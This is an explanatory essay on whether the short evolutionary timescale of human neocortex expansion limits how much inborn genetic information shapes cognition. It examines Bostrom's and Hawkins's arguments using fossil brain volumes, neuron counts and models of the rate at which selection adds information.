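# How much genetic information underlies human cognition: the argument from the rapid expansion of the neocortex

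## The argument from a short evolutionary timescale

The rapid expansion of the neocortex bears on how much of human intelligence comes from inborn brain wiring and how much from learning. The neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, is far larger in humans than in other apes, and the difference arose within a few million years, a short time in evolution. If natural selection adds detailed design to an organism only slowly, the extra human tissue cannot contain much of it, and most of what that tissue does in an adult must come from a general capacity to learn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded from this in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that engineers may need to know rather little about the brain to build a machine with human-level intelligence.

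### Neurons, synapses and the neocortex

Neurons are cells that send brief electrical pulses to one another. They meet at synapses, and the stronger a synapse is, the more effect an arriving pulse has on the receiving cell. Much of learning consists of changes in these strengths. The usual count for the whole human brain is 86 billion neurons, which Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended against critics of its small sample and its method. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, most of which is neocortex. The cortical figure is uncertain, since the counting studies that Pittella (2024) brings together in *The uniqueness of the human brain* have averages from 10 to 21 billion. Each cortical neuron forms some 7,000 synapses, for a total of about 150 trillion according to *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases*.

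A larger brain region does not always have more neurons. *The evolution of human-type consciousness* points out that the neocortex fills about four-fifths of the brain's volume but contains only about a fifth of its neurons. The cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the head, contains two-thirds of the neurons in an eighth of the volume. When people speak of the human brain's expansion, they usually mean weight or volume. Pittella gives weights of about 1,400 grams for an adult human brain and 390 for a chimpanzee's.

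### Genomes, bits and what counts as innate

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, a sequence written in four chemical letters. The human genome is about three billion letters long. In information theory, a bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one letter out of four takes two bits, so the human genome can store at most about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

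This is an upper limit on storage, and it overstates how much information selection has put there, because many letters could change without affecting the animal. A stricter measure counts how far selection has narrowed the possibilities. A position holds two bits if only one of the four letters works and selection removes the others, one bit if two letters work equally well, and none if any letter will do. The same measure can be applied to the organism. If selection has cut the possible forms of a brain circuit from 1,024 to one, it has supplied ten bits about that circuit, however many letters of DNA that took. Bostrom did not estimate how many bits of inborn wiring the brain contains. His term "content-specific information" is closest to the measure on the organism. It refers to the extent to which inherited development settles the wiring for a particular subject matter before the individual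 has learned anything.

A trait is innate if inherited developmental processes produce it rather than learning. Content-specific wiring is innate wiring that serves one subject, such as faces or grammar. A general learning mechanism is also innate, since nobody acquires it by learning, but it isn't specific to any subject. Both sides of this debate therefore accept that genes build the brain, but they disagree about whether genes also supply much of its knowledge.

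### Entering knowledge by hand, or letting a system learn

Bostrom's interest in the question came from a problem in artificial intelligence. Even if computers become fast enough to match a brain, somebody still has to supply the software. One way is to write the knowledge in by hand. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started such a project, CYC, in 1984, and his staff codified common sense as logical statements. According to Lenat's own account in *CYC*, by the mid-1990s they had spent a person-century writing about a million axioms, over a vocabulary of some 100,000 general concepts. The work went on for decades more. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Yuxi Liu (2025) put the eventual total at around 30 million assertions, after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and judged the project a failure.

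In 1998 Bostrom thought CYC was unlikely to persuade a sceptic that superintelligence was near. He favoured what he called the bottom-up approach, in which researchers copy the brain's learning rules and initial structure, connect the system to the world, and let it learn from adults and objects as a child does.

A learning rule is the procedure by which experience changes the strengths of connections. Hebb's rule, a simple one with some biological support, strengthens a connection when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Backpropagation, which engineers already used widely in the 1990s, compares a network's output with the correct answer and works backwards through the network to adjust each connection. A training signal, such as a reward, an error or something to predict, determines what the system learns. The initial architecture is the arrangement of areas, cell types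 and connections that exists before any learning.

### Bostrom's premises

Set out step by step, Bostrom's reasoning runs as follows.

1. Besides adequate hardware, the bottom-up route needs suitable learning rules, an adequate initial architecture and a rich flow of sensory input.
2. Sensory input is easy to provide, and the brain probably uses only a few learning rules. The initial architecture is the serious problem.
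3. Reproducing the architecture would be unexpectedly difficult if each cognitive function depended on its own elaborate inborn design.
4. The evolution that set humans apart intellectually from their ape-like ancestors took a relatively brief time.
5. In so brief a time, evolution cannot have put very much content-specific information into the added cortex.
6. Neocortex in general is highly plastic when young and looks much the same from region to region, so the rest of it does not seem to depend on elaborate function-by-function design either.
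7. Hence the amount of neuroscience that the bottom-up route requires "may be very limited".

Bostrom discussed sensory input only briefly, since cameras, microphones and touch sensors already existed, and robot limbs and a loudspeaker could make the exchange interactive. He was more speculative about learning rules. He thought that Hebb's rule would need to be supplemented by reward-driven learning and perhaps by other kinds not yet discovered, but that there might be as few as two or three rules in total, and that science was not far from knowing them. He argued that such a small number was plausible but gave no experimental evidence for it. He also thought that backpropagation scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, which the large networks of later decades disproved.

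The project could fail if the brain depended on elaborate inborn design. Bostrom imagined a brain that relied on "a colossal amount of genetic hardwiring", laid down over aeons, with a separate and hopelessly complicated structure for every function. Ruling this out removes one obstacle, but it does not show that the amount of hardwiring is very limited. Bostrom allowed that engineers might have to do considerable hand-coding to get the cortical architecture right, and he wrote that the brain is not a uniform blank slate at birth.

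The paper discusses the timescale in one sentence, at the end of a reply to an objection. The objection is that a large cortex cannot be enough for human intelligence, because whales and dolphins have bigger cortices than humans but lack abstract language. Bostrom replied that the missing ingredient might be very simple, perhaps a low-level drive in the human cortex to learn about abstract relationships, which would be of no use to a dolphin. He thought it more likely that human cortex has some structural developments that other animals lack, but that these could result from changes in a few basic parameters. Since the process was brief, he argued, evolution "cannot have embedded very much content-specific information" in the additional cortical structures.

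Later neuron counts have weakened the objection from whales. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts the human total at 12 to 16 billion cortical neurons, against 6 to 11 billion for large-brained animals such as whales and elephants, whose cortical cells lie further apart. The number of neurons probably matters more for computation than the size of the cortex. The same review finds that the human number is about what one would expect of a primate with a brain that size. This fits Bostrom's suggestion of a few changed parameters, although a neuron count cannot show how the neurons are wired.

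In drawing his conclusion, Bostrom singled out cortical plasticity, the ability of one part of the cortex to take on work that another part normally does, as the most important consideration. The short timescale was a supporting point, so rejecting it is not enough to answer the paper. Bostrom did not deny that adult brains have specialised modules, but he claimed that most of the information in them comes from the senses and from self-organisation during development, and comparatively little from the genes. On this basis he made "a wild guess" that neuroscience would take about fifteen years to learn enough.

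### Hawkins's version: many copies of one circuit

Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who founded the neuroscience company Numenta, gave the timescale more prominence in his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He observes that the major expansion of the human neocortex took just a few million years. He writes that this is probably too short for evolution to discover "multiple new complex capabilities", but ample time for it to "make more copies of the same thing".

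Bostrom argued for a limit on what can have happened and only hinted at a mechanism. Hawkins proposes that the neocortex grew by adding copies of a circuit that already worked. This idea rests on cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that all parts of the neocortex run roughly the same algorithm, which the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle put forward in the 1970s. If the hypothesis is right, the neocortex could grow with little new genetic information. For example, a change that makes the precursors of neurons divide for longer could enlarge the cortical sheet without any new instructions about what the extra neurons are for.

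Hawkins does not calculate how fast evolution produces capabilities, so "probably" is a fair hedge. The word "multiple" also limits his claim, because a period too short for ten new complex designs may be long enough for one, and a defender of an inborn faculty for language needs only one. Hawkins has other grounds for his view that do not depend on dates. For example, people can program computers and make ice cream, skills for which natural selection could not have produced dedicated circuits. This is good evidence that humans have some general means of learning, but it does not settle whether older skills, such as recognising a face, also rely on dedicated circuits.

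Hawkins also sets aside the rest of the brain more firmly than Bostrom does. He calls the neocortex the organ of intelligence and thinks a builder of intelligent machines can do without the intricate older structures beneath it. If he is wrong about the older structures, the engineer has more to copy than the cortical circuit, and how quickly the cortex grew is irrelevant.

### From a short time to little information

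Neither author says how short is too short. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, date the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, which gives an outer limit for anything that evolved only in humans. At 25 years to a generation, this comes to between 220,000 and 250,000 generations. If selection can add at most *r* bits of information per generation, then over *G* generations

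added information ≤ *r* × *G*.

The limit now depends on *r*, the number of bits gained per generation. At one bit per generation, the human line could have gained at most about 250,000 bits, or 31 kilobytes, roughly the text of a long magazine article. At a thousand bits per generation, the limit would be 31 megabytes, enough for several dozen novels. These rates are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that calling a few million years "relatively brief" is not enough by itself to support the premise.

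The limit is tighter for the cortex than for the whole organism. Changes in human gait, hair, digestion and resistance to disease also count toward the same limit. Of the information that concerns the brain, some will have affected growth, metabolism and the timing of childhood rather than specifying any particular cognitive content. The content-specific information in the added cortex must therefore be smaller than the total, perhaps much smaller, although the formula does not show by how much.

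### Added and inherited information

The most important limitation of the argument is that it covers only the genetic information about the brain that the human line acquired after it split from the chimpanzee line (the "added information"). Humans also share a great deal of such information with apes and earlier animals, and the short period of human evolution places no limit on this inherited information.

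Vertebrates have existed for some 500 million years, and for much of that period the ancestors of humans were small animals that bred young. If one assumes a generation a year, there were about 2,000 times as many generations before the split as after it, and the ceiling *r* × *G* rises in proportion. The true amount may be far below that ceiling, because mutation keeps eroding what selection has built, and part of selection only repairs the damage. But the timescale argument does not rule out a large inheritance from before the split. The neocortex itself has a long ancestry despite its name, since it has a counterpart in birds and reptiles, the pallium.

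Hawkins's picture of copying shows how the cortex could gain a lot of tissue with little added information. Printing three more copies of an encyclopaedia takes only a short instruction and makes the pile of paper four times as high, but each copy is as long as the original. Similarly, evolution could have enlarged the cortex by duplicating tissue full of intricate inborn wiring. This would add very little information, and each new piece of cortex would be as complex as the old. A short timescale is therefore compatible with both a simple cortical circuit and a very complicated one.

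Human evolution started from a working ape brain. An engineer building a mind from scratch does not have one, and so must supply or replace whatever inherited features intelligence depends on, however long ago they evolved.

Bostrom's remaining considerations have to cover this older part, and he intended them to apply to the whole neocortex. He relied on a 1997 review by Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski, who argued that the developing human cortex is largely free of structures for particular domains. He cited children who recover functions after early damage to the cortex, and newborn ferrets whose auditory cortex became sensitive to visual features when experimenters routed visual input into it. If cortex that normally handles sound can learn to handle sight, its inherited wiring cannot be very specific to sound, whether it is five million or a hundred million years old. Finally, he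 pointed out that similar layers, cells and kinds of synaptic interaction recur across regions of the cortex, which suggests that one description may serve for the whole sheet. They recur even across species, which suggests that little changed on the way to humans.

Bostrom conceded that this reasoning applies only to the neocortex. No other region can take over from the hippocampus, which people need to store new facts and episodes, and he described such parts of the brain as more primitive. He also asked whether removing certain small patches of neocortex at birth might prevent some high-level ability from ever developing, and left the question open.

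None of these considerations shows that the inherited learning mechanism is simple. Plasticity shows that a mechanism can deal with many subjects, but a general-purpose learner might itself need an intricate design, refined over hundreds of millions of years, with dozens of cell types and carefully timed periods of growth. Sameness across the cortex would mean that a scientist has to work this design out only once, but the design could still be long. On its length, Bostrom had only his guess about two or three learning rules.

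Bostrom's conclusion is about how much neuroscience the engineers need, so it also requires some link between the size of the brain's inborn design and the work of discovering it, or of discovering something else that does the same job. A short design can take a long time to find. For example, a six-digit code for a safe contains only about 20 bits, but a burglar with no clues may have to try a million combinations. Engineers may also get a long design easily if they can read it off a brain or let a computer search for it.

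### What would have to be measured

Observation could support or weaken each premise. The least controversial is that a rich flow of sensory input is easy to provide. The others need evidence from several sciences.

| Premise | What one would have to measure | A result that would damage it |
|---|---|---|
| The brain uses only a few learning rules | How many distinct rules and training signals cortical learning needs, and how much detail each one takes to state | Many rules, each peculiar to one area or one kind of cell |
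| Human intellectual evolution was brief | When the brain and the neocortex grew, and whether their internal organisation changed at the same time | Major reorganisation well before the split from chimpanzees |
| A brief period adds little content-specific information | The greatest number of bits that selection can add per generation, and how many human-specific DNA changes affect the wiring of the brain | A high rate, together with many changes that build circuits for particular subjects |
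| The neocortex in general lacks elaborate inborn designs for each function | How far cortical areas differ before experience, and how well one area does another's work | Detailed, subject-specific wiring that forms without the relevant input and that other areas cannot replace |
| The engineer can leave out most of what evolution built elsewhere in the brain | How much inborn content lies outside the neocortex, and whether learning fails without it | General intelligence that depends on many intricate drives and reflexes |
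| A small inborn design requires little neuroscience | How much work it takes to find a design that learns as well as a brain, with and without help from biology | A short design that nobody can find except by long study of the brain |

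## Fossil and anatomical evidence on how the human neocortex grew

Fossil skulls show when the human brain grew, and comparisons with living apes and monkeys show roughly what was added. The wiring is harder to study because no fossil preserves it, and much of the evidence on connections in living humans comes from indirect imaging.

### The record of skull volumes

An endocast is a cast of the inside of the braincase, which follows the outer shape of the brain that once filled it. Researchers either make a physical cast and measure how much water it displaces, or extract the space digitally from a CT scan. Most fossil skulls are broken or crushed, so researchers usually have to reconstruct the missing parts first. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, cite a skull from Ngawi in Java that measured 870 millilitres by water displacement and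 959 by digital extraction. They think the condition of the fossil usually causes more error than the choice of method.

An endocast shows the brain's overall size, general shape and some of its surface folds, although specialists often disagree about which fold is which. It does not show how large each region was, including the neocortex, how densely the neurons were packed or what they connected to. Because the neocortex makes up most of a living human brain, researchers use growth of the braincase as a rough proxy for growth of the neocortex.

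The volumes below come from the compilation by Tattersall and colleagues. From *Homo habilis* onwards the dates are rounded conventional ones.

| Species | Approximate date (million years ago) | Mean volume (ml) | Range (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 | 360–370 | – | 1 |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5–4.3 | 300–350 | – | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
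| *Homo habilis* | about 2 | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.9–1.5 | 825 | 750–900 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.5–0.1 | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 0.7–0.2 | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 0.4–0.04 | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | 0.3–0.01 | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 | – | over 500 |

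A chimpanzee's brain averages 405 millilitres. The early hominins (members of the human line and its extinct side branches) therefore had brains of about ape size, and that of *Australopithecus afarensis* was only a tenth larger than a chimpanzee's. The oldest entry, *Sahelanthropus*, is also doubtful because it is older than the genome-based date for the split from chimpanzees, and some researchers do not accept it as a hominin.

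*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils covering 3.19 million years, or 127,600 generations of 25 years. Brain size showed little net change until about 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, paused again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. These dates are approximate because the age of a typical specimen is uncertain by about 100,000 years.

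Growth began 80,000 generations ago, about a third of the way back to the split from chimpanzees. The two growth phases took up about 48,000 of those generations. Over the long run, a one-litre brain grew by an average of only about a hundredth of a millilitre per generation, while people alive at the same time commonly differ in brain volume by more than 100 millilitres.

Large brains did not evolve in every hominin lineage. *Homo naledi* in southern Africa still had a brain of about 500 millilitres some 300,000 years ago, and *Homo floresiensis*, on the Indonesian island of Flores, had one of about 430 millilitres as recently as 100,000 years ago. Gingerich excluded both species from his analysis because he considered them separate from the lineage that led to modern humans.

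### Gradual growth or jumps

Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge argued that individual hominin species hardly changed and that average brain size rose because larger-brained species were more successful. *Through Time and Across Traits* points out that such a trend would exist only across the whole group of species, with no directional change within any one of them.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 hominin skulls spanning some seven million years. They separated change over time within each species from differences between species, accounted for body mass and shared ancestry, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible dates, family trees and classifications. Relative brain size rose within species, and it rose faster in later ones such as *Homo heidelbergensis* and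 the Neanderthals. The number of times a lineage had split did not predict relative brain size. The body mass data are a weak point because 184 of the skulls had no estimate, so the team drew values from those known for the species.

An earlier analysis by Du and colleagues (2018), *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, supports this. It attributed 64 or 88 per cent of the overall trend to change within lineages, depending on how many species one recognises. But the trend looks gradual partly because fossils are few and poorly dated. When Du and colleagues compared the observed rate with a model of generation-to-generation change, the best explanation was short episodes of selection separated by pauses or random drift, all too brief to distinguish in the fossil record. Gingerich's phases also depend on how the fossils are grouped. With intervals of 50,000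 years instead of 100,000, the growth phases became indistinguishable from random change, and with intervals of 200,000 years, the pauses did.

The number of generations in the timescale argument differs by less than a factor of two between steady growth and Gingerich's two phases. Much shorter bursts would reduce it further. But selection could have altered the brain's wiring while its size stayed constant, so a pause in growth doesn't shorten the time available for redesign. Under any of these patterns, the growth in size needed very little information, because picking one brain volume out of a tenfold range, in steps of one per cent, takes about eight bits on the measure applied to the organism.

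It is also uncertain how much of the growth was due to selection. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, fitted six models of evolution to the shapes and sizes of 63 fossil and 24 recent *Homo* skulls. In the lineage leading to *Homo sapiens*, random drift best fitted the main change in braincase shape, and stasis best fitted braincase size. Steady directional selection got almost no support. These results are weaker evidence against selection than they sound, because the method penalises complicated models, the skulls formed only a few successive groups, and all the measurements came from the outside of the skull. *Accelerated evolution increased craniofacial divergence between humans and great apes* reports evidence for selection from a comparison of living species, in which the human skull had changed about twice as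 much as a neutral model predicts.

Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, found that the observed growth in brain volume lay 2.1 or 3.4 standard deviations from what drift alone would produce, depending on the model of drift, so some selection seems likely. Averaged over the long run, that selection could have been very weak, with a standardised strength of about 0.01, compared with an average of about 0.3 for body measurements in wild populations. Any growth due to drift added no genetic information, since drift does not favour one outcome over another.

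### More neurons, packed as in other primates

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has argued since the 2000s, including in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain on a larger scale. She dissolves brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counts a sample of them. This avoids the problem that neurons are packed much more densely in some regions than in others, but it destroys all evidence of how the neurons were connected.

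The human cortex has some 16 billion neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives estimates of 8 billion for the chimpanzee, about 9 billion for the gorilla and orangutan, and 1 to 3 billion for macaques and baboons. So the number of cortical neurons roughly doubled while the volume of the brain more than tripled. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* puts the chimpanzee's whole brain at 28 billion neurons, which leaves about 20 billion outside the cortex, compared with 70 billion in humans. On these estimates, the human line added some 8 billion neurons in the cortex and 50 billion elsewhere, presumably mostly in the cerebellum.

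The claim of ordinary scaling rests on the brain's proportions. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the mass expected for a primate with that many neurons, and so do its cortical volumes of grey matter (mostly cell bodies and local connections) and white matter (long-range fibres) match expectations. The ratio of cortical neurons to neurons in the rest of the brain also fits the primate pattern, and it is higher in some other primates. The cortex has about a fifth of the brain's neurons, which is within the range of 12 to 25 per cent that Pittella gives for most mammals. These proportions are also consistent with Hawkins's view that the cortex grew by copying, but they don't show how the cortex is wired.

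### Whales, dolphins and elephants

Neuron counts weaken the objection that whales and dolphins have larger cortices than humans but no language, because primates pack cortical neurons unusually densely. The closest living relatives of whales are the even-toed hoofed mammals. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports that one of them, the giraffe, has 1.7 billion neurons in a cortex of about 400 grams, while a gorilla's cortex of about the same weight has an estimated 8.9 billion. The African elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum and only 5.6 billion are in the cortex.

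Humans therefore inherited dense packing from earlier primates, and a primate can gain many neurons from a moderate amount of extra cortex. The reply should not rest entirely on dense packing, though, because estimates of neocortical neuron numbers in whales and dolphins vary widely with the species and the counting method. One count of the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, gave more than twice the human number.

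If that count is right, Bostrom must rely on his other reply, that dolphins may lack something simple, such as a drive to learn about abstract relationships. This is possible, since a learning system with no tendency to attend to a subject may never master it, however large it is. But Bostrom did not identify the drive or the parameters, so his reply is hard to test, because dolphins would lack grammar whether the missing difference was simple or very complicated.

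The argument from a short timescale does not apply to the comparison between humans and dolphins, because their cortices have had more than 80 million years to diverge since their last common ancestor. A dolphin could lack some elaborate structure that primates evolved long before there were hominins. Only the comparison with chimpanzees isolates what the human line added in a few million years.

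### Evidence of reorganisation

Several findings suggest that the human brain is more than an enlarged ape brain. The longest dispute is about the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and in holding information in mind. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites figures from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann that put this region at nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans, 17 per cent in chimpanzees and about 10 per cent in small primates. Gabi and colleagues counted cells and concluded that the prefrontal share of cortical neurons did not expand in primate or human evolution, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016). Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag (2020), in *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, also accept that the human frontal cortex as a whole is not disproportionately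 large compared with that of great apes, although certain areas within it are.

Part of the disagreement arises because some studies measure a region's share of the cortex and others its share of neurons. A region can occupy more of the cortex without containing a larger share of its neurons if its cells lie further apart, leaving more room for fibres and synapses. Changeux and colleagues report such a change in prefrontal cortex, where neurons are several times less dense in humans than in macaques. Brodmann's percentages also rise from small primates to chimpanzees, so some of the human figure may continue a primate trend.

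Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary expansion of connectivity between multimodal association areas in the human brain*, found that association areas, which combine information from several senses, are more extensively connected to each other in humans than in chimpanzees. This difference is harder to explain by a uniform enlargement of the cortex, but it is still a difference in the amount of connection between broad regions and does not identify an inborn circuit for a particular subject matter.

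The fossils also hint that the brain's organisation and size changed at different times. According to Tattersall and colleagues, small-brained australopiths were making stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago, a skill beyond today's great apes, and their brains did not grow then or afterwards. *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain barely larger than a chimpanzee's. In *Homo sapiens*, Hublin and Changeux describe 300,000 years, or about 12,000 generations, in which brain size stayed fairly stable while the frontal, temporal and parietal regions and the cerebellum reorganised and the whole brain became rounder. Püschel and colleagues did find growth within the species over time, so this stability is open to question. A rounder skull is also weak evidence about wiring, and stone tools depend on teaching as well as on anatomy. Still, skull volume is evidently a poor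 guide to when the way the brain works changed.

Humans also mature more slowly than chimpanzees. *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* reports that brain volume grows from 400 cubic centimetres at birth to 1,350 in adulthood in humans, and from 145 to 385 in chimpanzees. Humans are thus born with about 30 per cent of their adult brain volume and chimpanzees with about 38 per cent. The human brain also has a growth spurt in the first two years that the chimpanzee brain lacks, and synapses in the human prefrontal cortex keep reorganising into a person's twenties. Of all the reported differences, slower maturation fits Bostrom's argument best, because it needs a change in timing, which may take little genetic information, and because it lets experience shape more of the brain while the brain is still growing.

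### How enlargement alone changes the wiring

Some of this reorganisation may have followed from growth itself. The number of synapses on each neuron stays roughly constant from small brains to large ones, because there is no room for it to rise in step with the number of neurons. The chance that two randomly chosen neurons are connected is then roughly

synapses per neuron ÷ number of neurons.

Changeux and colleagues use round figures of 10,000 synapses per neuron and 10 billion neurons, which give a one-in-a-million chance that a neuron connects to any other given neuron. Doubling the number of neurons halves that chance if the number of synapses per neuron stays the same. Fibres also reach across a smaller fraction of a larger brain, so most connections become relatively local.

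In a sparse network, activity dies out unless neurons form modules, which are groups with many connections inside and few outside. Changeux and colleagues expect larger brains to have more modules, nested within one another. They cite simulations in which highly modular networks retained longer sequences than less modular ones. They connect this with working memory, citing a task on which humans managed about three items and trained monkeys managed one or fewer. As the cortex expands, its sensory areas also move apart, and signals between them pass through more intermediate areas. In their account, these extra stages allow more abstract representations.

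Randy Buckner and Fenna Krienen proposed a similar idea, the tether hypothesis. As Zimmer (2013) describes it, neurons in smaller-brained ancestors were tied into a fairly simple pattern of connections, and expansion broke those ties, leaving many neurons free to form new circuits. Under both proposals, a small genetic change, such as one that enlarges the cortex, could alter wiring across the whole brain without specifying each new connection.

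The argument from sparsity is weaker when humans are compared with chimpanzees. Changeux and colleagues often compare humans with macaques, whose cortex has about a tenth as many neurons as a human's. A chimpanzee's cortex has half as many neurons as a human's, so by the formula above it is only twice as densely connected. It is not obvious that a twofold difference in density could explain why humans have language and chimpanzees do not.

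The number of cortical areas raises a similar doubt. Changeux and colleagues cite maps with 129 areas in the macaque and more than 180 per hemisphere in humans, and they say these counts fit a theory that the number of modules grows with the square root of the number of neurons. Humans have nine or ten times as many neurons as macaques, so by that rule they should have about three times as many areas. The human map has 1.4 times as many, and researchers drew the two maps by different methods. The maps support little more than the claim that the number of areas grew more slowly than the number of neurons.

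Changeux and colleagues call their proposal a "working hypothesis", and much of the support for it comes from artificial networks. They also rely on what they call a genetic envelope, the rich set of developmental instructions that humans share with other primates. Given that envelope, they think a larger storage capacity and working memory needed little or no genetic change beyond what enlarged the brain. Their proposal thus supports the view that little genetic information was added on the human line, but it does not estimate how much information the shared envelope contains.

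## Mathematical limits on how fast selection adds genetic information

Most of the human brain's growth took place within the past 80,000 generations, so the limit on the added information depends on *r*, the number of bits that selection can add per generation. Proposed values range from a fraction of a bit to many thousands of bits. Researchers disagree mostly about the effect of sexual reproduction and the role of chance.

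### How survival adds information

If each pair of animals has 16 offspring and the population stays the same size, an average of two of the 16, or one in eight, survive to breed. Suppose one newborn in eight carries a certain inherited variant, and all the carriers survive while all the others die. The variant then goes from an eighth of the population to all of it in one generation. Picking one possibility out of eight takes three yes-or-no questions, so selection has supplied three bits.

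With 16 offspring per pair, no variant can spread faster than this, because its share of the population can at most multiply by eight in a generation. A variant that starts in one animal out of 1,024 has ten bits to go, so it needs at least four generations. For *N* offspring per pair, the same reasoning gives

information gained per generation ≤ log₂(*N*/2) bits.

By this calculation, four offspring allow one bit and 32 allow four bits. Each doubling of the number of offspring adds only one bit, so even very fertile species gain little.

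Selection for all of an animal's traits also depends on the same limited number of deaths. If half of the newborns have better eyesight and half, independently, have better resistance to disease, only a quarter have both. To make both traits universal in one generation, three-quarters of the newborns must die. In a species with four offspring per pair, that leaves one survivor per pair, too few to maintain the population. Accidental deaths also reduce the number of offspring, but add no genetic information.

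### Kimura's estimate

The geneticist Motoo Kimura used this kind of reasoning to estimate how fast genetic information accumulated over the whole of animal evolution. He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic make-up would arise by chance. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, calculated the rate of increase by dividing the "substitutional load", the fitness a population loses while selection replaces one gene variant with a better one, by the natural logarithm of 2. His value of 0.199 for the load gives about 0.29 bits per generation.

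In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Kimura estimated that higher animals had accumulated around 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) of genetic information since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago. He thought this information accounted for their improved organisation compared with their Cambrian ancestors. His estimate fell within the range of 10 million to a billion bits that the physicist Walter Elsasser had suggested for the human organism.

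Kimura derived the figure of 0.199, rather than measuring it, from the hypothesis that evolution keeps the total load as small as possible and from J. B. S. Haldane's estimate that a species replaces one gene variant about every 300 generations. He checked the hypothesis against mutation data from fruit flies. The total also depends on the assumption that evolution kept to this standard rate for half a billion years, so it is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

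### Worden's speed limit

Robert Worden of University College London applied the idea to the human brain. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) restated and defended a limit he first published in 1995. He measures information in the phenotype, the observable body and behaviour, rather than in the DNA. If half the members of one species have blue eyes and half have brown, while all the members of another have blue, the second species has one bit more. A species whose adults weigh 50 kilograms give or take 5 also has one bit more than one whose adults weigh 50 give or take 10. The measure has no absolute zero, since biologists may always find more traits to include, but it can be used to compare two species or two generations.

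Worden's limit on the long-run growth of this quantity is about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation for the whole animal, where *N* is the number of offspring per pair. Actual rates would usually be much lower. In his eye-colour example, blue-eyed animals survive 20 per cent better than brown-eyed ones. Blue eyes would then take about 25 generations to spread from half the population to 99 per cent, so the species would gain about 0.04 bits per generation.

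He allows for short bursts above the limit. If a mole's genes still contained the instructions for eyes, turned off by a single switch, its descendants could regain eyes within a few generations. Nearly all of the apparent gain in genetic information would come from the old instructions. Hawkins's proposal that the neocortex grew by copying an existing circuit relies on the same kind of reuse.

For the brain, Worden starts from about 100 million generations of animals over more than 500 million years. Assuming, "for illustration", that selection adds a tenth of a bit per generation to the design of the nervous system, he gets a rough upper limit of 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, on the design complexity of any animal brain. Because the rapid enlargement of the human brain took up only the last 2 million years, he concludes that at most a few per cent of its design information is peculiar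 to humans, and that it grew by adding more circuits of much the same kind. He also uses the limit to argue against an account of language by Noam Chomsky and colleagues.

Worden equates 2 million years with 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long. The figure should be 80,000, but his conclusion still holds. If humans gained three bits per generation and all of them went into the brain, they would have added 240,000 bits, or 2.4 per cent of 10 million.

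A more serious difficulty is that Worden compares the most information selection could have added in each period, which may differ from what it did add. If earlier animals had accumulated only a tenth of what the limit allowed, while the human line reached its limit, the human addition would be about a quarter as large as the inheritance. Worden's percentage therefore depends on the assumption that both periods came equally close to the limit.

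If the limit is sound, though, it supports a stronger conclusion than Bostrom drew, because it would also cap the inherited information about the brain at little more than a megabyte.

### MacKay's model of recombination

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in a 1999 preprint and again in a 2003 textbook. He modeled a genome as *G* bits, each good or bad, and defined an individual's fitness as the number of good bits. In each generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives.

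In a population of random genomes of 100 million bits, the average individual has 50 million good bits, with a standard deviation of 5,000. If the survivors of selection reproduce by copying themselves with a few mutations, the copies have little new variation for selection to act on, and MacKay found that the population gains up to roughly one bit per generation. In sexual reproduction, recombination gives each child some stretches of the genome from one parent and some from the other. Children are on average neither better nor worse than their parents, but some happen to inherit the better stretches from both, so recombination restores a spread of several thousand bits in every generation. Removing the lower half of a bell curve raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or about 4,000 good bits here. For a genome of *G* bits, MacKay's rate with recombination is therefore of the order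 of √*G* bits per generation, which is 10,000 for this genome.

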